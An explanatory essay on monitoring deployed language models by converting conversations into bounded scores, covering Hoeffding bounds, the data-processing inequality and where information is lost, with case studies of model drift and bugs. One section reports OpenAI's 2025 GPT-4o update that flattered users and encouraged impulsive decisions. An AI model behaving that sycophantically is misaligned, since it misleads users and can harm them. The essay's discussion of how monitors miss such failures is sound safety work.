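# Turning model text into bounded scores for deployment monitoring, and what the conversion loses

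## How a stream of model text becomes a series of scores

Deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after its release, on requests from real users. When the system runs on a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to text), there are usually far too many conversations to read. Operators therefore pass each conversation through a scorer, which returns a number, most often between 0 and 1, and they track how the numbers change from day to day.

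A support assistant for an online shop might hold 10,000 conversations a day. The system here is the whole product: the model, its instructions, the help pages it searches and the tools it can call. At two minutes a conversation, reading one day's output would take 333 hours, or a full working day for about 42 people. Automated rating costs far less. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) priced a call to a cheap judge model (a language model prompted to rate another model's output) at about 0.02 US cents and a call to a strong one at about 0.16 cents, for inputs of roughly 600 tokens (word fragments). At those prices, the shop would pay 2 dollars a day for the cheap judge or 16 for the strong one. Long transcripts would cost more, but hardly enough to change the decision to automate.

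Models need monitoring after release even if they were tested carefully beforehand. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that a model can answer the same input differently each time, and that a controlled test leaves out much of what real users do. The report, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, also found that the field has few agreed methods and has not settled what to measure.

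### From conversation to alarm

The pipeline starts with a log, in which each record holds the prompt, the response and any later feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a reopened ticket. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, an open convention for such records, has fields for the messages in both directions, an identifier linking the turns of a conversation, the name of the model that replied, and the name and value of any evaluation score. Real logs are less complete, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as one barrier. They also cite a workshop participant's warning that mostly unhappy people answer pop-up surveys. If 300 of the shop's 10,000 customers fill in the survey, the average rating describes only those 300.

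The next step is to score each item, which requires deciding what counts as an item. For the shop, it will be one whole conversation. Scoring each turn would give perhaps 60,000 scores a day instead of 10,000, but six turns with the same annoyed customer are not independent pieces of evidence.

The operator then summarizes each day's scores as a single number, such as the mean or the share of conversations above some threshold. Suppose the scorer rates answer quality, with 1 as best, and the mean over the first four weeks is 0.82. The operator uses those weeks as the baseline and compares each new day's mean with it. Li's monitor counts a decline only when the mean falls more than 0.05 below the baseline, to allow for noise in the baseline. Practitioners in workshops run by Rao and colleagues said the field still lacks both baselines and "deviation thresholds", so a figure like 0.05 is best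 read as one engineer's choice.

The last step is the alarm. Li describes the usual industry setup, in which a judge model scores each interaction, a dashboard tracks the rolling mean (the average of the most recent scores), and an on-call team gets a page when that mean drifts down.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts all this in a compact notation. Interaction number t is

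X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t),

where P_t is the prompt with its context, R_t is the response, and U_t is any feedback from the user, a tool or the environment that arrives after the response. F_{t-1} stands for everything on record before interaction t. The score is

S_t = φ_t(X_t, F_{t-1}),

with φ_t as the scorer. The alarm time is

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(S_1, …, S_t) > b},

which is the first moment at which a statistic W_t, computed from all the scores so far, exceeds a threshold b. The operator picks b so that false alarms stay rare while the system behaves as it did in the reference period. When the alarm does go off, Xie's list of responses runs from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature.

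The subscript on φ means that the scorer can change from one interaction to the next, as scorers do in practice.

The term F_{t-1} reflects Xie's main argument, which is that interactions depend on one another. Users adapt to earlier answers, people edit the documents a system searches, tools create feedback loops, and a model update affects all interactions at once. A payment outage at the shop might bring 1,500 customers with the same question in one morning, and the assistant will get most of them right or most of them wrong. Statistical methods that treat each conversation as an independent draw from a fixed distribution will then understate the uncertainty.

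### Why operators want bounded scores

Teams use bounded scores partly for convenience. If every scorer returns a number between 0 and 1, a team can put quality, politeness and policy compliance on one dashboard and write rules such as "page someone if the mean falls below 0.75". But scorers don't all use the same scale. According to OpenTelemetry's convention, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another, and the convention's example of a score value is 4.0, which is outside the 0 to 1 range. Someone has to fix the direction and the range, and even then a 0.8 from one scorer doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as a 0.8 from another.

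Bounds also prevent one extreme score from distorting the day's mean. Among 10,000 scores between 0 and 1, a single conversation can move the mean by at most 0.0001.

More importantly, bounded scores allow error guarantees that hold however the scores are distributed. Li's alarm guarantee, for example, requires "no distributional assumptions beyond boundedness". This matters because scores seldom form a bell curve. Classifier scores tend to cluster near 0, and judge scores take only a few values.

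The basic result of this kind is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for sums of independent variables. For the mean of n independent scores, each between 0 and 1, it becomes

P(|observed mean − true mean| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Suppose the shop wants the true mean to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. The right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so 2nε² must be at least ln(40), which is 3.689. With ε = 0.02, this gives n ≥ 3.689 / 0.0008, so 4,612 conversations are enough, however the scores are distributed within the interval. Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples the number needed, to about 18,400. A full day's 10,000 conversations give a margin of about 0.014.

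Hoeffding's bound requires more data than the normal approximation because it assumes nothing about how scores are distributed within their range. For a yes-or-no score with a rate near one half, the normal approximation requires about 2,400 items, roughly half as many, and the gap is much wider for rare events. If the assistant gives wrong policy information in 2% of conversations, a margin of 0.02 is useless because it is as large as the rate itself. Estimating the rate to within 0.002 would take 461,000 conversations by Hoeffding's formula, or 46 days of traffic, but about 19,000 by the normal approximation, which takes into account the small variance of rare events. Hoeffding's bound suits averages in the middle of the scale but requires far more data than necessary near the ends, where many of the failure rates that operators care about lie.

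A second weakness is that the inequality assumes the conversations are independent. If the 10,000 conversations came from 2,000 customers with five near-identical conversations each, the effective sample would be 2,000 and the margin would be 0.03, not 0.014. The operator can partly solve this by drawing 4,612 conversations at random from the day's finished log. The inequality then holds for the mean of that log however the conversations depend on one another, because the randomness comes from the draw. But the result only describes what happened that day, and dependence is just as much of a problem as before when estimating how the system tends to behave.

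The daily mean can also hide a local failure. Suppose 200 conversations about refunds go badly and their scores fall from 0.8 to 0.1. Across 10,000 conversations, that lowers the mean by 0.014, which is about equal to the margin of error. If the monitor tracks refunds as a separate topic with 1,000 conversations a day, that topic's mean falls by 0.14, against a margin of 0.043 (or 0.055 after widening it to cover ten topics at once). In Li's experiment with a mild decline confined to one topic, a monitor that tracked topics separately detected the decline, but one that pooled them never did at any of three sampling budgets.

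A 95% guarantee applies to a single comparison. An operator who compares every day's mean with the baseline can expect up to 18 false alarms a year. Some monitors therefore use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that a team can check at any time without raising the error rate.

### Ways to bound a quantity

Some quantities have natural bounds and need only a change of scale, which loses no information. If x lies between a and b, then (x − a)/(b − a) lies between 0 and 1. A rating r on a five-point scale becomes (r − 1)/4. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) uses two standard scores for probability forecasts, the Brier score (0 to 2) and the spherical score (−1 to 0). Halving the Brier score and adding 1 to the spherical score puts both between 0 and 1. Li takes the gap between a judge's score and a human's, which runs from −1 to 1, adds 1 and divides by 2.

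Other quantities have no upper limit. The shop's assistant could take 3 seconds to answer, or 300. Clipping sets a cap, for instance min(x/60, 1), where x is the delay in seconds, so every delay of a minute or more scores 1. This is easy to explain, but it doesn't register differences above the cap. If the slowest answers go from 70 seconds to 300, they still score 1.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is a smooth alternative that maps any real number to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Many classifiers use it as their last step. Near the ends of the scale, large changes in the raw number barely change the score. Raising the raw number from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0.5 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 6 raises the score only from 0.982 to 0.998.

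The fourth way is to rank each new item against a baseline. Its score is the share of baseline items with a lower raw value, so an answer slower than 90% of the baseline answers scores 0.9. As long as nothing changes, the scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their mean of about 0.5 is a convenient reference. Ranks discard distance, so any item above the highest baseline value scores 1, no matter how far above it is. The baseline also has to stay fixed, because ranking each day's conversations against one another would give a mean of about 0.5 every day, even if the assistant broke.

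A guarantee about the bounded score applies to the raw quantity only if the score is a simple rescaling of it. For example, Hoeffding's inequality applied to clipped delays bounds the error in the mean clipped delay, but the mean raw delay in seconds could be any amount higher.

### Three families of scorer

The simplest scorer is a fixed rule, such as assigning 1 if the answer contains the phrase "I can't help with that" and 0 otherwise. Most monitoring needs a scorer that can handle paraphrases.

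A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to output a number for each of several categories. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free service that screens text and images for harmful content, describes 13 category scores between 0 and 1, each giving the model's confidence that the content belongs to that category. In the guide's sample output, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and below 0.003 for the other eleven categories. Such scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 86% of the items scoring 0.86 for violence contain violence.

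Embedding distances need no labels. An embedding model turns each text into a long vector of numbers, with texts of similar use close together, and the score is the distance between the new text and some reference. The shop might measure how far each answer about refunds is from the answer its staff approved. If the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1, then (1 − cosine)/2 is a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the answer is unusual, though it may still be correct.

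To use a judge model, the operator writes a rubric that describes the property and each point on the scale. For example, an answer might score 1 if it contradicts the shop's returns policy and 5 if it states the policy in full. The judge reads the conversation and the rubric and returns a rating. A judge model is the easiest scorer to adapt, since a new property takes only a new paragraph of instructions. It is also fragile, because a reworded instruction or an update by the judge's provider can shift every rating.

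### Errors and drift

When a team flags every conversation whose score passes some threshold, the scorer can miss conversations that have the property it is meant to detect, or flag ones that don't. Suppose that one day 200 of the shop's 10,000 conversations contain wrong policy information. The base rate, or prevalence, is the true share of items with the property, here 2%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of items with the property that the scorer flags. If it flags 160 of the 200, its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of items without the property that it leaves unflagged. If it leaves 9,310 of the other 9,800 conversations unflagged, its specificity is 95%. Moving the threshold usually raises one of these rates and lowers the other.

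With these figures, the dashboard will show 160 correct flags and 490 false ones, for a total of 650. That is a rate of 6.5%, when the true rate is 2%. Good conversations outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among the good ones produces more false flags than there are bad conversations.

System drift is a change over time in the system's behaviour or in the requests it receives. For example, if a shop shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the help page that its assistant searches, the assistant will give more wrong answers even though the model hasn't changed. According to Xie, drift can begin in the model, the prompts, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the refusal policy.

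Scorer drift is a change in how the scorer rates the same text. OpenAI once replaced its moderation classifier with one built on GPT‑4o, and *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced that the probability scores were now calibrated to reflect how likely the content is to match the category. A team that switched in the middle of a series could see its scores jump that day with no change in what users or the assistant wrote. According to OpenAI's current guide, the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

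The two drifts can look identical on the dashboard. Li separates them by having the current judge regularly rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled items. The shop's new returns policy cannot alter those old texts, so if their scores change, the judge has changed.

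## What is lost when a text becomes one number

An anchor set can confirm that a judge still rates old texts as it used to. But even a perfectly consistent judge can give the same scores while the texts change. Suppose the shop's judge gives 0.80 both to a curt answer that states the whole returns policy and to a friendly answer that leaves out the exception for sale items. If the assistant gradually becomes friendlier and less complete, the dashboard will still show 0.80 while customers start sending back sale items that the shop won't accept.

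Texts that receive the same score form a group. An operator who sees only the score can tell which group a text belongs to, but not how it differs from the others in that group. Scores from 0 to 1 with two decimal places allow 101 groups, so the shop's 10,000 daily conversations average about 99 per group.

Let P be the distribution of texts in one week and Q the distribution in the next. If P and Q give every group the same total probability, the scores will have the same distribution in both weeks, however much the probabilities of individual texts have changed within the groups. Neither a larger sample of scores nor a better statistical test can detect such a change.

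### The data-processing inequality

The general result is the data-processing inequality: no function of the text can make two distributions of text easier to tell apart. One version uses the total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A is any set of texts. Each set corresponds to a yes-or-no question about a text, such as "does it mention sale items?", and the distance is the largest gap that any such question can produce between the two weeks. It runs from 0 for identical weeks to 1 for weeks with no text in common. If someone picks a week by coin toss and draws one text from it, the best possible guesser will name the right week with probability (1 + TV)/2.

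Writing P_φ and Q_φ for the distributions of the scores, the inequality is

TV(P_φ, Q_φ) ≤ TV(P, Q).

Every question about a score ("is it below 0.5?") is also a question about the text ("does the scorer give this text less than 0.5?"). The largest gap among questions about scores therefore can't exceed the largest gap among questions about texts.

Suppose that in the first week 60% of the answers about refunds are curt and complete, 20% are friendly and incomplete, and 20% are wrong. In the second week, the first two shares swap. The total variation distance between the two weeks of text is 0.4, so the best guesser correctly guesses which week an answer came from 70% of the time. If the judge gives 0.80 to both of the first two kinds and 0.20 to wrong answers, the distance between the scores is 0, and a guesser who sees only the score can do no better than 50%.

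The same inequality holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)],

which measures how fast evidence for P over Q builds up when the texts really come from P. Here too D(P_φ‖Q_φ) ≤ D(P‖Q), and when the right-hand side is finite the two are equal only if P(x)/Q(x) is the same for all texts within each group. A score with that property loses nothing that matters for telling these two weeks apart, though it may lose a great deal for some other pair.

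All this assumes that the operator uses the same scorer in both weeks. A judge can answer somewhat randomly, as long as a given text has the same chance of getting each score in both weeks. If the scorer drifts between the two weeks, the inequality doesn't apply.

An operator can sometimes detect a suspected change with less data by using a score built for it than by comparing raw text. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best possible test, run by someone who knows both distributions, and an operator has only samples. Suppose wrong policy answers rise from 2% to 4%. With a perfect scorer for that property, about 1,140 conversations from each week give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Now suppose an analyst instead tests 5,000 features of the text, such as the frequency of each common word, and one of them tracks the wrong answers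 perfectly. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the analyst has to run each test at a level of 0.00001 (5% divided by 5,000), which raises the requirement to about 4,000 conversations from each week. The drawback of the targeted score is that it detects other changes poorly or not at all.

### Six places where information disappears

The inequality applies at every step from conversation to chart, so no later step can restore what an earlier one removed.

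The first loss comes before any scoring, when the operator decides how much the scorer reads. Suppose a shop shortens its 30-day returns window. An answer that promises 30 days was right before the change and is wrong after it, but a scorer that reads only the answer must give it the same score on both dates. Similarly, a scorer that reads only the last exchange can't take into account that the customer said in the first message that the coat was on sale. Operators often have to cut long transcripts in this way because scorers have input limits and cost more to run on longer text.

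Next, the scorer merges several properties into one. If quality is the average of accuracy and politeness, an answer with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.7 for politeness scores 0.80, and so does an answer with the two numbers reversed. The assistant could trade a good deal of accuracy for charm without moving the score. Keeping the two numbers separate avoids this particular loss, although each of them still merges many smaller things. (Whether "accuracy" measures accuracy at all is a separate problem, known as construct validity.)

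Bounding the score is the third step that can lose information. Clipping gives every raw value above the cap the same score. A sigmoid gives each raw value its own score, but rounding then merges some of them. For example, a dashboard with two decimal places shows 1.00 for raw values of both 6 and 8. If the score is a calibrated probability, those values correspond to odds of about 400 to 1 and 3,000 to 1.

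Rounding also loses information in the middle of the scale. A judge that must choose a whole number from 1 to 5 will give a 4 to an answer that deserves 3.6 and to one that deserves 4.4. On the 0 to 1 scale, both get 0.75 instead of 0.65 and 0.85. This loss matters less for averages when answers vary widely, because a general decline then moves some answers across a rounding boundary and lowers the mean.

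Thresholding is rounding to two values. If the shop flags conversations that score above 0.5 for rudeness, 0.51 and 0.99 each count as one flag. The flagged conversations could go from mildly brusque to abusive without changing the flag rate. But if 500 of the day's conversations moved from 0.49 to 0.51, the rate would rise by five percentage points.

The last step is averaging. Suppose every answer scores 0.80 one week, and the next week 90% of answers score 0.87 and 10% score 0.17. The mean is still 0.80 (0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.17).

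| Summary of the scores | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.21 |
| 5th percentile | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Share below 0.50 | 0% | 10% |

At the shop, 1,000 customers a day would get very bad answers, and a monitor that tracks the mean would raise no alarm. A monitor that tracks the median would report an improvement. The difference between the two weeks is lost only in the averaging, because the total variation distance between their individual scores is 1, which means that any single score is enough to tell which week it came from.

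Adding the 5th percentile or the share below 0.50 to the dashboard would catch this change, but any short list of summary statistics will miss other changes that don't affect any of them. Storing the full histogram of scores takes almost no space and prevents most of this last loss, but it doesn't prevent the earlier ones.

### When the loss is useful

An operator often wants to lose information. The shop's assistant can word a correct answer in thousands of ways, and a monitor that reacted to each new wording would be useless. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) discarded information in this way in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared two versions of the same model. For each question, they recorded whether the final answers differed and ignored differences in the reasoning, so a maths answer of 12 counted as unchanged even if the model had reached it another way.

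Privacy is another reason to keep scores instead of text. A shop could delete transcripts after 30 days and keep the scores for years, and someone who saw a 0.80 for answer quality would learn almost nothing about the customer. Some scores are themselves sensitive, however, such as a high self-harm score attached to a customer number. Deleting the transcripts also means that whatever the scores left out can't be recovered. If the shop learns in June that the assistant has been omitting the sale exception, it can rescore the remaining conversations with a better rubric, but it can't find out when the omissions began if the older transcripts are gone.

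### Formatting marks in GPT-4's code

Chen and colleagues documented an early case of a score that changed for a reason its name didn't suggest. They tested the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eight tasks. For the coding task, they took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises with an automatic grader, and submitted each model's whole output. They called an output "directly executable" if the grader accepted it. The directly executable share of GPT-4's outputs fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

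The main cause of the drop was formatting. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in marks that a chat window uses to display code and that Python can't run. The grader accepted 26 of the 50 programs in March (52%) and 5 in June (10%) as the model wrote them. After the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, it accepted 26 in March and 35 in June (70%).

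The raw rate mattered to a company that fed GPT-4's output straight into other software, since that software would have broken. It was a poor measure of how well GPT-4 could program, because it grouped correct programs that had formatting marks with wrong programs. The apparent improvement in programming is uncertain. With 50 problems, and treating the two runs as independent samples, the 18-point rise has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The 42-point fall in the raw rate is much larger than its margin of 16 points.

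Formatting had the opposite effect on a task that required searching Wikipedia. GPT-4's rate of exact matches with the correct answer rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March version found the right answer but did not put it in the format the surrounding software required, so the software returned an error.

The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the study did not check whether the code was correct once the formatting marks were removed. It also objected to a task in which the models had to say whether a number was prime. All 500 numbers in the first version were prime, so accuracy was the share of "yes" answers. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They saw this as a change in the model's habits rather than its ability.

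The revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version called 99.7% of the numbers composite. This supports the critics' account of June but fits less well with their account of March, since a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the discrepancy. The critics had excluded numbers with factors below 30, but the revised study drew composites at random, so many were divisible by 2 or 5, and the March version could recognize those. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on which numbers are in the test. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

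Another result from Chen and colleagues resembles the equal-mean example. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% and 12.2% of its answers changed, so up to 8.2% of all its answers went from right to wrong and up to 4.0% from wrong to right. Some of this is chance variation between runs. When the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. They report no such check for the medical questions.

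Repeat runs of this kind are rare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviewed several studies of changing model behaviour, including this one, and found that none reports its measurement resolution, roughly the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether "no change" means the model was stable or the measurement was too coarse to detect a change.

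The rate at which a model directly answers sensitive questions also does not distinguish a refusal with reasons from a bare "sorry". Chen and colleagues put 100 such questions to the models and found that GPT-4's rate fell from 21% to 5%, which looks like a gain in safety. Its average reply also shrank over the same period, from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it had stopped explaining its refusals.

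### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what the company's checks had shown before the launch.

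The offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test also looked good. In it, a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, even though staff had already discussed the risk.

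Users may click thumbs-up because an answer solved a problem or because it flattered them, so the rating merges at least two properties. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This is a worse failure than a score that stays flat, because a more sycophantic model can earn higher ratings. The update had also added thumbs ratings to the training reward signals, so the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause it.

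Lost context also played a part. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Someone may enjoy being told that quitting a job is a brave idea and regret quitting a month later, but a rating given right after the conversation doesn't reflect that regret.

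In a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions. OpenAI largely agrees, and promised to block future launches on qualitative grounds even when the metrics look good. The testers were right this time, but it's hard to know how much weight such impressions deserve in general. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but didn't report in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, their unease is a weak signal.

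OpenAI also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. This is the right fix for sycophancy, but it won't detect problems with properties that nobody has thought to score.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

From August to early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded some answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback, and that the company's evaluations didn't capture the problem.

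Starting on August 5, the first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

Misrouting 0.8% of requests would barely change an average score. If each misrouted request lost 0.5 on a quality score between 0 and 1, which would be a severe drop, the mean would fall by only 0.004. Estimating a mean to within 0.004 takes about 115,000 conversations under Hoeffding's inequality, compared with about 290 to estimate it to within 0.08, the fall that misrouting 16% would produce. Anthropic has more than enough traffic for the larger sample, but ordinary changes in what people ask would probably move the mean by more than 0.004.

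About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, a much larger share than the 0.8% rate per request suggests. Small rates per request add up for heavy users. If the rate stayed at 0.8% and each request were routed independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. But the routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on a wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up messages. A mean over requests doesn't distinguish between a thousand people with one bad answer each and fifty people with twenty each.

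The second bug made the model occasionally produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. A general quality score might dip only slightly for such an answer. A count of characters from unexpected scripts would normally be close to zero, so even a handful of cases would stand out. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The third bug, an error in the software that translates the model's code for Google's chips, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

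Anthropic says its evaluations failed partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final result can therefore record a success despite a mistake along the way. The company also plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that part of the problem was where they ran before. If a bug affects only live traffic, it won't appear in the answers collected by a separate test, so even a perfect scorer would miss it.

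The postmortem shows that Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the repair. They limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Few users would want the company to drop these controls, even though they can delay repairs.

### Two episodes from 2026

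Seven months later Anthropic had a similar problem. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a month of complaints to three product changes. They affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations again didn't reproduce the problem at first. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

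One of the changes, made on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers. Anthropic's internal tests had found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, and the company accepted the trade. Users didn't, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. The decline was visible in the test scores, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

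The second change contained a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. From March 26, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn of those sessions, instead of only once. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A scorer that reads one reply at a time could easily miss this, because a repeated suggestion can look sensible on its own. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. The company needed more than a week to find the cause.

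The third was an instruction, added on April 16, to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later removed lines from its instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. A drop that small is easy to miss: if the 3% means three percentage points on a pass rate near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 4,400 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

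OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much more benign episode, in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company contrasts this with bugs that show up as a collapse in an evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. Shrivastava's *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% and mentions of gremlins by 52% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the increase to training rewards for a playful "Nerdy" personality and found that it had spread to answers that didn't use that personality.

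A rare word can still be rare after its use rises by 175%. A judge that rated answers one at a time would have been unlikely to lower any answer's score, because a single use of "goblin" does no harm. Counting the word across all answers easily reveals the trend, but nobody sets up that count until someone has noticed the word.

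## Classifier scores

A classifier learns from labelled examples which words and combinations of words go with each label, so nobody has to list the words in advance, as they would for a word count. The shop could train one on 5,000 old customer messages that staff had marked as abusive or harmless, then use it to score every new message for abuse.

### From text to a number

The classifier first converts the message into a vector h, often several hundred numbers long. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant:

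z = w·h + b.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this sum, the logit z, into a score. A logit of 2.2 gives 0.90. If the score is a true probability, the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and 2.2 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1.

With several categories, developers can give each one its own sigmoid, so that a message can score high for both threats and profanity. Or they can use the softmax function,

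s_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j),

which makes the scores add up to 1 and suits labels that exclude one another. The choice matters for trends. Under a softmax, the score for threats can fall simply because the same messages now contain more profanity. OpenAI's moderation scores for the war film can't come from one softmax, because those for violence and graphic violence alone add up to more than 1.

### Guard models

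A guard model is a language model that developers have trained further to label text as safe or unsafe. Operators mostly use guards to block bad prompts and answers, but a guard's score can also feed a monitor. The guard reads its instructions, a safety policy and the conversation, and then writes a label. Before it writes anything, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the score uses just two of them:

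s = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)).

Dividing through by the numerator gives the sigmoid of z_unsafe − z_safe. With logits of 4.3 for "unsafe" and 2.1 for "safe", the difference is 2.2 and the score is 0.90. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) obtained scores from nine guards this way in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*.

The formula ignores every token except "safe" and "unsafe". A guard that puts 90% of its probability on "unsafe" and 10% on "safe" scores 0.90, and so does one that puts 45% on "unsafe", 5% on "safe" and the remaining 50% on other tokens. The second case suggests that the guard isn't handling the input properly. Operators can spot such cases by logging the probability that falls outside the two labels, which adds almost no overhead.

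Some guards have more than two labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a guard with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. If the probabilities for a message are 0.40 safe, 0.35 controversial and 0.25 unsafe, its score for "unsafe" is 0.60 in strict mode and 0.25 in loose mode.

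Qwen3Guard returns its verdict as text, but its weights are public, so an operator who runs it can read the token probabilities and set a threshold on them. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing product, objects that Qwen3Guard leaves no threshold to tune, which is true for anyone who sees only the text. Token probabilities are harder to get from closed models. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, could not measure calibration for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the APIs did not supply them.

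LLaDA-Guard, a guard from Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, works in the opposite direction. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. The logit is

log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe),

and a sigmoid turns it into a score. The idea is that the whole text has to fit the label, so that one alarming phrase can't settle the matter alone. The drawback is cost, since the default setting requires six reconstructions where an ordinary guard needs a single prediction.

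### Ranking and calibration

A classifier can rank abusive messages above harmless ones well and still give scores that are wrong as probabilities. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

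A classifier might score three abusive messages 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each abusive message with each harmless one gives 12 pairs, and the abusive message scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same. But a monitor that flags scores above 0.5 would then flag none of the messages instead of three.

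AUROC also requires both positive and negative examples. If 1% of messages are abusive, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no abusive messages, in which case AUROC can't be computed.

Calibration concerns the values themselves. A scorer that gives 0.01 to every message is perfectly calibrated when 1% are abusive, though it is useless for finding them. To measure calibration, an analyst sorts labelled items into bins by score and compares each bin's mean score with its share of positives. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

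ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |mean score in bin m − share of positives in bin m|.

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 labelled messages.

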